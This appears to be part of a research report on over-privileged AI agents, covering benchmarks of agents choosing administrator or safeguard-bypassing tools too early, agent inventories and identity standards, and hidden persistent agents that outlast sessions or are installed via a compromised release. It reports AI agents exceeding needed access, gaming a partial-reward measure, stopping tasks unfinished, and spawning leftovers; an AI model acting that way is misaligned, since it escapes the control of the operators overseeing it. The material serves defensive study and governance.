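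Errors caused most of GPT-5.2's failures. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Most models were most likely to fail when the powerful tool offered administrator rights or a way around safeguards. They were less likely to choose tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from choosing excessive tools, meaning those with more access than the task needed. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing excessive tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its rate of choosing excessive tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training teaches a model to recognise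 harmful requests, so it does not address which tool the model uses for a harmless one, such as updating a student's record.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer ordinary tools. Training began with 1,994 examples of good behaviour and continued on simulated tasks, with the highest reward for finishing with ordinary tools alone and a penalty for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. General abilities declined little; the largest loss was about 4% of one model's score on a test of tool selection. However, the simulated tasks used the same pattern of errors as the benchmark, in which a second attempt always works. The results may therefore overstate how well the preference would carry over to real services, where a tool may stay broken.

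### Instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues also told models to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry before using a more powerful one. This helped, but less after repeated errors. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They tested nearly the same instruction. They also tested labelling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, as elastic least privilege would.

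The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool too early, and how often it completed the task without ever using one. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: instruction | Too early: instruction and labels | Safe completion: no help | Safe completion: instruction | Safe completion: instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
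| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

Labels alone also reduced early use of powerful tools, for example from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B. The same model's safe completions barely rose, from 18.8% to 21.5%. In most of the scenarios that seemed to improve, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. The benchmark's measure doesn't count this as a failure, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Irrelevant labels giving a typical response time didn't reduce early use on any model,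 so the effect comes from the content about privilege.

During training, Yang and colleagues gave the model partial reward when it used a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one, and their measure doesn't count such cases. Some of the fall from 64.9% to 27.0% may therefore reflect the model using powerful tools later rather than avoiding them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low safe-completion rate for a different reason. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. A user might prefer that to an override, but the task was still not done. The instruction to retry raised its safe-completion rate to 30.0%.

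Parkinson and colleagues recommend instructions and labels only in addition to enforcement, and they warn that labels must come from a source that untrusted text can't alter.

### The cost in completed work

The measured losses in agents' usefulness from tight permissions are mostly small. On AgentDojo, Progent left the completion rate unchanged or slightly lower without an attack, with every agent model tested. It raised the rate during attacks because the agent was no longer diverted.

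On five of the eight models in the October study, the instruction to prefer less powerful tools raised total completion or left it nearly unchanged, because it also told the models to retry. It lowered completion by three to four points on Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, and by about eleven points on Llama-3.1-8B. When the tool descriptions also contained labels, Llama's completion fell from 82.0% to 53.9%. After an error, Llama often called tools that didn't exist, and more often with labels in the descriptions.

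These results don't settle the matter, because the conditions in both tests favoured tight limits. In ToolPrivBench, an ordinary tool can always finish the job, so no agent fails a task for lack of a powerful one. In the main Progent tests on AgentDojo, the agent could use non-sensitive reading tools freely and got every expansion of its permissions that it asked for. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks under a policy fixed at the start than under one that could expand. The objection therefore has some force against permissions that nobody can widen, but much less against permissions that start narrow and grow on request.

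Permissions that grow on request depend on users making good decisions about what to approve, and the studies include little data on those decisions. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. This share doesn't show how many decisions a user would face in a day's work, how long each would take, or how often the user would decide wrongly.

Shi and colleagues also don't report how often Progent refused a call that the task needed. Completion rates can hide such refusals, because an agent may still complete the task another way after wasting several steps. They don't report the delay Progent adds either, although it queries a model about the policy after every tool call. AC4A's demonstrations measure none of these things.

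Attack tests can also miss excess access. A policy that let the agent move any of the user's meetings would pass AgentDojo unless one of the attacks tried to move a meeting. Finding the excess would require listing the permissions each task needs, as in the table for the budget meeting, and comparing them with what the policy allowed.

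## Agent inventories: what they record and how complete they are

An organisation can compare an agent's permissions with its task only if it knows that the agent exists, what it is for and what it can access. An agent inventory records this information for all of the organisation's agents. Before setting one up, the organisation has to decide what counts as one agent.

### What counts as one agent

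Suppose a company sets up an agent to summarise supplier invoices at its four offices. All four offices use the same configuration (model, instructions, tools and permissions). A scheduled job at each office starts the agent every evening, and each run divides the invoices among ten sub-agents.

| Unit of counting | Count | What the count hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Unrelated agents that use the same model share its entry |
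| Configuration | 1 | The agent runs in four places, perhaps with four credentials |
| Scheduled job | 4 | Sub-agents, and any runs that a person starts by hand |
| Running instance, one evening | 44 | Which instances share a configuration, so one change would fix them all |
| Running instance, 30 evenings | 1,320 | The same, and none of the instances may still be running |

Two companies with identical software could therefore report one agent and 1,320 agents, and both would be right by their own definitions.

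In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) count instances, because two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one user's chat session. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity company Orchid, instead recommends treating each agent as an application, according to Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026). His approach is closer to counting configurations than instances.

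Standards developers have the same difficulty. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion at a recent IETF meeting about the identifiers that OAuth gives to applications. People had not always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to the software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters once an agent creates a sub-agent, because any service the sub-agent calls has to distinguish it from the agent that created it.

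An operator can record both the system and its instances. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier of the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, where all instances of a system share the first part. The company could keep one inventory entry per office and record the second part in its logs for each run. A sub-agent that exists for a minute doesn't need its own entry if the parent's entry permits it and the log records which parent started it.

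Chan and colleagues also suggest giving each new chat a new instance identifier and keeping the old one when a user reopens a saved chat. Replacing or fine-tuning the underlying model would change the system identifier, because the new version may behave differently. In an inventory, a change of model should therefore at least lead to a new review, even if nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

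### A sample record

The company might record the agent at its London office as follows. The entries are invented, and the last column gives a question each field would help answer during an incident.

| Field | Entry | Question in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `invoice-summary-london` | Which agent produced this log entry? |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Who can explain what it was doing and decide to stop it? |
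| Purpose | Summarise new supplier invoices | Was this action part of its job? |
| Model and version | Model X, version 3.1 | Which other agents might have the same fault? |
| Tools | Read an invoice; save a summary | What could it have done? |
| Credentials | Token 114 (reads the invoice folder); token 115 (writes to the summary folder) | What has to be revoked? |
| Network access | Cloud storage and the model provider | Where could data have gone? |
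| Where it runs | Container on the finance server | Where are the process and its files? |
| What may start it | Scheduled job, every day at 18:00 | Was this run expected, and could it start again? |
| Parent agent | None; may start up to ten sub-agents | Which other agents have to be stopped? |
| Last activity | 4 December 2026, 18:07 | Was it running at the time? |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Is the approval of its access still current? |
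| End date | 30 June 2027 | Should it still exist? |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed an "agent card" that includes many of these fields. The card can list an agent's tools, permissions and goals, the people and companies behind it, and whether a user or another agent started it.

The credentials field is easy to get wrong because people may record a token's purpose instead of what it allows. At PocketOS, such an entry would have said the token was for managing internet domains, although it could also delete production data. Katmor therefore lists "effective authority" separately from credentials. To fill in that field, someone has to look up the token's permissions at the service that issued it. The credentials entry should name the token but not contain the token itself, since many people may need to read the inventory.

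### Registration, changes of owner and retirement

An organisation can keep its inventory more complete by refusing to issue credentials to an agent that has no entry. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the consulting company, describes this order of steps:

1. A person approves a registry entry that names the agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and level of risk.
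2. When the agent starts, its software presents evidence of what code is running, on which platform, and what launched it.
3. An attestation service checks the evidence and issues a short-lived identity document, which the agent can use to prove its identity to other services.

If the attestation service also checks the registry before each renewal, an agent whose end date has passed will soon lose its access. But this only controls credentials the organisation issues to agents. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo write that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials. They add that agents running on users' own machines make a central repository hard to manage.

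Organisations that already have many agents can import them into an inventory from the platforms where staff built them. Okta now offers this for Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio, and Amazon's Bedrock and AgentCore. An import can only copy what the platform stores, so someone may still have to add the agent's purpose and the person accountable for it, who may not be its builder. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, recommends that whenever an agent is created on any platform, the organisation should add it to the inventory, record its purpose and the person accountable for it, and review its permissions.

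In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be accountable for the results, and that an agent should not be in production if nobody can name its owner. If the owner changes jobs, the inventory needs to list a new one before the old owner's account closes, or warnings about the agent may go to nobody. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest that such updates could be made with SCIM, an existing standard for creating, changing and removing identities across many systems at once.

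To retire an agent, someone has to turn off whatever starts it, revoke its credentials and close its record. Closing the record is better than deleting it, because investigators may need it later. Chan and colleagues note in their paper on visibility that an agent's effects can appear after it has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept long afterward.

Organisations seem to be worse at retiring agents than at reviewing their permissions or documenting their purpose. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in its survey reviewed agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented their purpose. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully.

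### Approved agents and observed agents

An agent inventory can list the agents that people have approved or the agents found by searching the organisation's systems. Okta's discovery product builds the second kind of list, partly from data about employees' computers and the access employees grant to outside applications. A separate Okta product then controls what agents may do.

An organisation learns most by comparing the approved list with the observed list. An agent only on the observed list is unregistered. An agent only on the approved list may have stopped running or may run somewhere the search did not cover. An agent on both lists may still be doing things that aren't in its record, so Katmor recommends comparing its approved purpose with its observed behaviour.

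This comparison needs more than totals, because two lists of 50 agents could each include eight that are missing from the other. Both lists also have to count the same unit. If the invoice company's search counts running instances, it could find 44 agents where the approved list has four, even though none of them is unauthorised.

The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes knowing roughly which agents are running, which is enough for daily operations, from being confident that every agent is identified and under control. Neither list alone provides that confidence, because the approved list omits unregistered agents and the observed list covers only the places someone searched.

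### From Chan's proposals to NIST's project

In January 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued for visibility into AI agents, which they defined as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They had regulators and the public in mind as well as the companies that run agents. They proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging their activity. They also noted that there was no reliable way to tell when an agent had created a sub-agent, a gap that affects any inventory.

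Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the identifiers in a June 2024 paper, which compares them to an aircraft's tail number, used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. In one of the paper's scenarios, a recommendation agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums and overload other services. Each service can revoke the agent's token, but this doesn't stop the agent elsewhere. If the agent presents the same identifier everywhere, the services can all report it to the company that runs it, which can then shut it down.

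Such an identifier is useful only if the recipient can trust that nobody altered it on the way, that it comes from its stated author, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues explained how digital signatures and existing encryption could provide much of this assurance. But an authentic identifier can still link to outdated information. They observed that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. They suggested limited experiments with identifiers, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and did not want services to exclude agents without them.

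*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the process IDs that an operating system uses to monitor individual programs and limit their resources. It also warns that attackers could use the identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

NIST has started with the easier case, in which one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It asks what information an agent's identity should include, and whether that information should be fixed or change with each task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

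In their August post, which draws on those comments, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent a separate identity tied to the user or system that operates it. They also note that many vendors are building agent registries. In October, NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The concept paper promises a practice guide with worked examples, but the project was still collecting comments in November, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it.

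No common registry exists across organisations. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposed one to the IETF in May, but it was an individual's draft, set to expire on 24 November. The US government also has no shared identity system for agents across its agencies, intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

### What the surveys measured

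Most of the evidence on how complete inventories are comes from surveys that security companies paid for. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance analysed the answers.

In that survey, 68% of respondents claimed high visibility into their organisation's agents. But 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Sixty-five percent reported at least one incident involving an agent.

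The 82% figure is the share of enterprises that reported discovering previously unknown agents, although the Alliance announced it as the share that "have" unknown agents. An organisation that searches carefully will make more discoveries than one that never looks. The phrase "agent or workflow" may also include ordinary automation that doesn't use a language model.

If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 33% of them claimed high visibility and also had an incident, because the two groups add up to 133%. Those answers are compatible, since an inventory can't prevent every incident and organisations that watch their agents closely may notice more incidents. The Alliance's announcement gives only the totals, so we can't compare incident rates between organisations with high and low visibility to learn whether visibility helps.

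Every organisation that reported an incident also reported harm to its business, most often exposed data. This suggests that respondents did not count harmless events, such as an agent trying to open a file and getting an error. If so, the 65% figure understates how often agents exceed their limits.

In an earlier survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 47% of organisations reported an agent security incident. The survey collected 445 online responses in September and November 2025, and Zenity, another seller of software for controlling agents, sponsored it, according to Claw Times. Incidents may have become more common between the two surveys as organisations used more agents, but the surveys don't establish a trend because they had different respondents and different sponsors helped write the questions.

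A figure for "visibility" means little without the question that was asked, because small changes in wording can make a large difference to the answers. Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The second question is stricter, so both answers may be honest.

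Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey sponsored by the identity company Aembit, found that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. In another survey, for Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls.

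All four of the Alliance's sponsors sell products for the problems their surveys describe. Even without that commercial interest, the surveys would be limited because respondents can only report agents they know about, and a security manager may not know what the sales team has built. None of the surveys counted agents, so they can't be used to work out what share of agents an inventory covers. To measure that, someone would have to search an organisation's systems independently and compare the results with its inventory. The search would miss some agents too, so the true share would probably be lower than the measured one.

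### Inventory first or identity first

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that organisations must know about their agents before any other control can work. Many companies let an agent act freely within set limits and involve a person only when it reaches a limit, but nobody can set limits for an agent they don't know about. The Alliance adds that a one-time list is not enough, because employees keep creating agents in many different tools, and an agent's reach can grow with each new prompt or connection.

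Others would start with identity, because agents change too quickly for lists to stay accurate. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) that existing access management systems assume long-lived human accounts. Agents may exist only briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once. The Coalition would give each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims. A service could then check the agent when it calls, instead of relying on an inventory entry last edited months ago.

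An inventory alone doesn't stop an unregistered agent. A service that accepts only verified agent identities would refuse it, unless the agent signs in with an employee's password, since the service might then treat it as the employee. Identity checks at services also don't affect an agent that only changes files on the user's own computer.

Flanagan points out that you can tell very little about whether to allow a request from knowing which software made it. If the invoice project ends in June but nobody turns off the scheduled job, the agent can still prove its identity in July. Only a record of the agent's purpose and end date would show that it should have stopped.

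Identity checks can also compromise users' privacy. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can link the agent's requests to one another and to the user, they could learn far more than any of them needs. A service can often confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it.

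Much of this dispute depends on whether the inventory lists running instances or approved agents. A list of the invoice company's 44 running instances is out of date by the next morning, as the identity-first side would expect, but its list of four approved agents changes only when somebody adds, alters or retires one. The company can therefore keep the four agents in its inventory and give each instance a short-lived credential that depends on the matching entry. This also helps keep the inventory accurate, because issuing a credential can update the agent's record of last activity, and an agent whose entry has expired can't get a new credential.

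The surveys don't compare organisations that started with an inventory to those that started with identity checks, so the argument for combining the two is based on how they work. The combination still misses agents that work through an employee's sign-in, because those agents never have to request their own credentials.

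## Hidden persistent agents: how they arise, are found and are removed

An agent that works through an employee's sign-in can easily be missing from the inventory. Such an unregistered agent is a hidden persistent agent if it keeps running, or keeps the means to run again, without authorisation or after its authorised work has ended. "Hidden" here means missing from the organisation's records. In most cases, probably nobody is concealing the agent.

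### How unregistered agents arise

Some agents are left running by accident after their project ends, as the invoice agent would be if someone closed its inventory entry without turning off its evening job.

Employees also set up agents without asking. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, consider this the most common case. The typical employee installs an agent to get work done, often without knowing that a policy exists. Others write their own, which can be a script of a few dozen lines with no product name or installer. Neither group is trying to hide its agents, but a smaller group is. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI at work, though the question covered chatbots as well as agents.

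An agent can also arrive inside software the organisation has already bought. Obsidian Security's *Shadow AI Detection* (2026) treats AI features that someone switches on in existing products as a separate category, because they bring no new supplier or internet domain to notice. The supplier added the feature deliberately, and an administrator may have enabled it deliberately too, without either thinking of it as an agent that belongs in an inventory.

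Intruders install some hidden agents on purpose. In February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release a version of Cline CLI, an open-source coding assistant, that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's mail. The Hacker News (2026) describes the installation as stealthy. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the release was available for about eight hours. The maintainers then replaced it, revoked the token and changed how they publish new versions. The entry describes OpenClaw as legitimate software installed without authorisation, so a scanner that looks only for malicious programs might have missed it.

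An agent can start another agent, or leave behind a script or scheduled job that calls a model. It may also open accounts, as agents at OpenAI did in 2026. The agent may do any of this as a step in an ordinary task, without the user intending it.

Canale and Soulis model what happens if such leftovers create more leftovers. Let X be the number of unapproved tools and scripts in an organisation, and A the number of employees using unapproved agents. From one month to the next,

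X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t),

where ρ is the number of items each of those employees creates in a month and δ is the share of existing items that people retire or abandon. A share φ of the items can create new ones without a person, at a rate of σ a month each. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even when no more employees take up agents.

In the model's example, σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, so the existing stock grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. Raising δ to 0.15 stops the growth, but the total still settles at ten items per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show the possible patterns. They know of no measurement of σ, so nobody can say whether any real organisation is near the threshold.

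### What can outlast a session

An agent can persist without a continuously running program. For example, ordinary, documented features of Claude Code can leave other things in place after a user stops working.

Recurring tasks in a local session run only while Claude Code is running, so closing the terminal normally stops them. But according to Anthropic, a user can move the session to the background, where it keeps running without a terminal. Resuming an old session also restores most of its unexpired scheduled tasks.

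Cloud scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers or the organisation's own, and continue when the user's laptop is closed. They don't need a timetable, because another program can start one by calling its address with a token, and so can an event in a GitHub repository, such as a new pull request. A task without a timetable has no next run time, so an administrator who looked only for timetables would miss it.

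Credentials can outlast both the process and the schedule. Anyone who holds the token that starts a cloud task can use it until its owner deletes or replaces it. Okta also highlights the tokens that outside apps receive when employees grant them access. Such an app may run on another company's servers, where removing software from the employee's laptop would not affect it.

Each new run gets its task from stored instructions. Claude Code treats a cloud task's saved prompt as its assignment, but not as approval for actions during the run. Local loops can take their default instructions from a file, and changes to it take effect the next time the loop runs. Instructions do nothing by themselves, but with a trigger and a working credential, they are enough to recreate the agent in a new process every night.

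### Evidence and its blind spots

Companies that sell discovery software disagree about where to look for agents. Michael Sentonas, president of CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint security, says the problem has to be solved on the endpoint, meaning the employee's computer or another device (Columbus, 2026). Okta (2026), which sells identity software, said in February that agents operate in the application layer, not on the network or the device. It has since added an inventory of agents on devices, built from CrowdStrike's data.

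Each kind of evidence covers some agents that the others miss.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and consent logs | Which app received access to which data, with what scopes and whose consent | Agents that use a copied key or the employee's own sign-in; consent given in browsers the company doesn't manage |
| Device records | Installed agents, running processes, configured MCP servers, and the device and user | Unmanaged devices, products the software doesn't recognise, and agents in virtual machines or the cloud |
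| Traffic to model providers | Connections to known model services | Models that run on the device, unknown services, laptops away from the company network, and often the program responsible |
| Platform lists | Agents that staff built on that platform, and their permissions there | Agents built anywhere else |
| Cloud accounts | Programs, schedules and service accounts that need no employee's laptop | Accounts the company doesn't know about |
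| Billing | New subscriptions and unexpected charges for model use | Free tools, and AI features included in existing contracts |

Consent logs can give early warning, because the entry appears when the employee connects the agent. Okta's browser plugin records each grant as the employee makes it, and Okta's *AI agent discovery in ISPM* describes a page where administrators can review the grants related to AI. The scopes in a grant show what the app is allowed to do, but not what it has done or whether it is an agent. A chatbot that reads a calendar and an agent that reorganises it could request the same access.

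Platform lists cover only the platforms they are connected to. Nudge Security's *Shadow AI agent discovery methods compared* (2026) names Copilot Studio, Agentforce, ServiceNow, n8n and Workato among the tools employees can now use to build agents. Okta's product at first found only agents built in Agentforce. A company that connects one platform and finds no unknown agents there may still have them on others.

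Billing records are probably the weakest evidence of agents that employees set up themselves. In the survey of 48,000 people, 70% of those who regularly used AI at work used free public tools. A Claude Code cloud task draws on its owner's existing usage allowance, so it may not produce a separate charge either. Billing records are more useful for finding agents that call a paid model service many times a day, because someone may question the total.

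Cloud tasks also make sign-in logs harder to interpret, because the tasks' code changes and Slack messages appear under the owner's name. An investigator can compare the time of each action with the task's run history.

### What device discovery records

Microsoft offers a preview of local agent discovery in Defender for Endpoint, its device security product. For each agent, Defender records the name, version, process, device and user, when it first detected the agent, and which MCP servers the agent can use. It also records whether the agent approves its own actions, which helps a security team decide what to examine first. Administrators can also trace which sensitive systems the device's users can reach.

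The preview covers only supported agents on Windows devices enrolled in Defender, and it doesn't raise alerts, so someone has to open the list and look. The feature covered OpenClaw when Microsoft (2026) announced it in May, with Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent to follow. A separate preview page in Microsoft's administration software is meant for governing what the company calls unmanaged agents.

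Lists of known products can't identify a script that an employee wrote last week. The obvious alternative is to look for behaviour typical of agents, such as a program that keeps a connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't work alone, because ordinary software does the same. They call two programs behavioural twins if one talks to a model and the other to some different service, but everything else about their processes and connections is identical. If β(p) stands for the observable behaviour of program p, and a detector f uses only that behaviour, then

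β(a) = β(b) implies f(β(a)) = f(β(b)).

The detector must therefore flag both twins or neither. Canale and Soulis concede that finer measurements, such as the timing of a model's replies, might distinguish real agents from real automation. Their argument applies to the simpler signals they tested.

Agent Detector also identifies the service at the other end of the connection and combines this with records of installed software, configuration and recent use. It does not read prompts or files. Its developers tested it on one Windows computer with 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless programs. For comparison, one rule based on behaviour found 9 of the agents and another found 10, but each flagged 4 harmless programs, including an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most of its runs and flagged none of the harmless programs.

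That result overstates how well the detector works, because Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing some of the same cases and scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. In another test, the agent connected only now and then, and 15 of 40 scans at random times found it. A third test used long-running connections to services that share internet addresses with unrelated sites. The detector could link these connections to a model provider for at most five minutes, because Windows keeps its record of recently used site names only briefly. An hourly scan would therefore miss many agents that were working normally. Continuous recording should find more of them, but Canale and Soulis did not test it, and it produces far more data to store and examine.

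### Comparing two lists

Suppose a company's inventory lists 120 agent configurations and a search of its systems finds 150. The company compares the two lists and finds 105 configurations on both.

| | Observed | Not observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Unregistered | 45 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 150 | Unknown | Unknown |

There are 45 unregistered agents. Subtracting the totals gives only 30 because the search missed 15 registered agents.

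The 15 registered agents that the search missed also allow a rough estimate of how many unregistered agents it missed. The search found 105 of the 120 registered agents, or 87.5%. If it was equally good at finding unregistered agents, the 45 it found are 87.5% of a total of about 51, so around 6 have not been found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two surveys.

The estimate is probably too low, because registered agents tend to run on platforms the company knows about, which are also the ones it can search. If the search found only half of the unregistered agents, there would be 90 of them, with 45 still not found. The estimate would also be wrong if some of the 15 no longer run, since the search could not have found those.

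Columbus reports a much larger gap at a Fortune 500 company, where CrowdStrike's software found 18,000 agents active on the company's devices in August 2026, though the company had approved only 300. The agents found included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The page's title describes the difference as 17,700 unapproved agents, but that figure is correct only if the search found all 300 approved agents and both numbers count the same thing. If the 300 were approved products or configurations and the 18,000 were copies on individual computers, one approved coding agent on 5,000 laptops would account for 5,000 of the 18,000. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 were shadow AI.

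Once a company has matched its lists, somebody has to decide what to do with each unregistered agent. Canale and Soulis cite a study that followed 27 unapproved systems, not specifically AI, after they were discovered. Organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed by either the IT department or the business unit that had created them. If an unregistered agent is doing useful work, the remedy is to give it an owner and an inventory entry.

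### Why alerts need checking

When unregistered agents are rare, even a good automatic detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a company has 2,000 user, service and application accounts, and unregistered agents use 40 of them. A detector that flags 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 36 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

| | Identities | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
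| Used by an unregistered agent | 40 | 36 |
| All others | 1,960 | 98 |
| Total | 2,000 | 134 |

Of the 134 alerts, 36, or 27%, are correct. If the company disabled every flagged account, it would interrupt 98 legitimate users and programs and still miss four agents. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half of the alerts to be correct.

Requiring a second signal can reduce false alerts. Suppose the company acts only when two detectors agree, each with the same error rates and each making its mistakes independently. Together they would flag about 32 of the agents and only 5 of the other accounts, so 87% of the alerts would be correct, but they would miss about four more agents than one detector alone. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a developer's build script could look suspicious in both the device records and the network traffic.

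No published test gives a false alarm rate that a company could use in this calculation. Agent Detector reports no false alarms among nine harmless programs, but even if those nine were a random sample of company software, a true rate of up to about 34% would be consistent with that result. Canale and Soulis propose running the detector silently on a group of employees to measure its errors before anyone sees a warning.

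Some findings are accurate but easy to misread. On Canale's own computer, the detector found folders left behind by three tools that were no longer installed. It also reported two active background services that belong to Claude's and Codex's desktop apps and run whether or not anybody uses the apps. An alert based on either finding would be accurate but wouldn't show that an agent was at work.

An investigator checking an alert needs to know what the agent was asked to do. OpenAI says ordinary device logs can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. When OpenAI's security software flags something Codex did, an AI system reads Codex's own logs, including the user's request, the approvals and the tool results, and sends its analysis to the security team. This works because OpenAI collects those logs, but for an agent that nobody registered, a company may have only the device's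 record and the employee's explanation.

Searching for agents also means monitoring employees. Canale and Soulis note that hourly findings about a named person add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent. They recommend limits on how long a company keeps the findings and who may query them. French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must consult the works council.

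### Preventing new ones

Prevention starts with refusing access to any agent that lacks a registered identity. That doesn't stop an agent that uses its owner's sign-in, but a company can block the easiest way to run a hidden agent on the products it supports, which is through a personal account. OpenAI makes its staff sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which records their activity in the workspace's logs. Those logs would not include activity from an employee's personal account.

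Registering an agent has to involve a decision by a person. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the software detected an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with an identity service without human involvement. Automatic registration would shorten the list of unregistered agents, but the new entry would show only that the agent exists. In Okta's process, an administrator registers a discovered agent and assigns it a human owner, who can then be asked whether the agent should continue.

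Default expiry keeps forgotten agents from running indefinitely. In a local Claude Code session, a recurring task runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A user who needs the task for longer has to create it again. Default expiry works even on items that nobody knows about, provided the software that runs them enforces the limit. It therefore raises δ in Canale and Soulis's model for these items too, although they argue that a company can't deliberately retire something it hasn't found.

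Expiry also interrupts useful work. A team that depends on a nightly check will not want to renew it every week, and Anthropic directs such users to cloud or desktop tasks, which are meant to last. These tasks most need an end date, and a company can set one by having their credentials expire on the review date in the inventory. A person should have to approve the renewal, because a forgotten agent that can renew its own access will keep running indefinitely.

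The remaining measure is to withhold the right to create accounts, schedules or further agents unless a task requires it. This lowers σ, the rate at which agents' leftovers create more leftovers. The invoice agent, for example, may start up to ten sub-agents but does not need to create a user account. Claude Code has a setting that disables its local scheduler and stops any tasks already scheduled. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can also turn off cloud tasks for all members, and some Enterprise organisations can allow them by role.

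A company that permits cloud tasks should check what each one can access. By default, a new task includes all of its owner's connectors, the links to services such as Slack or an issue tracker, and it can read and write through them. A task that only summarises bug reports would start with access to everything else its owner had connected. Anthropic tells users to remove the connectors a task doesn't need.

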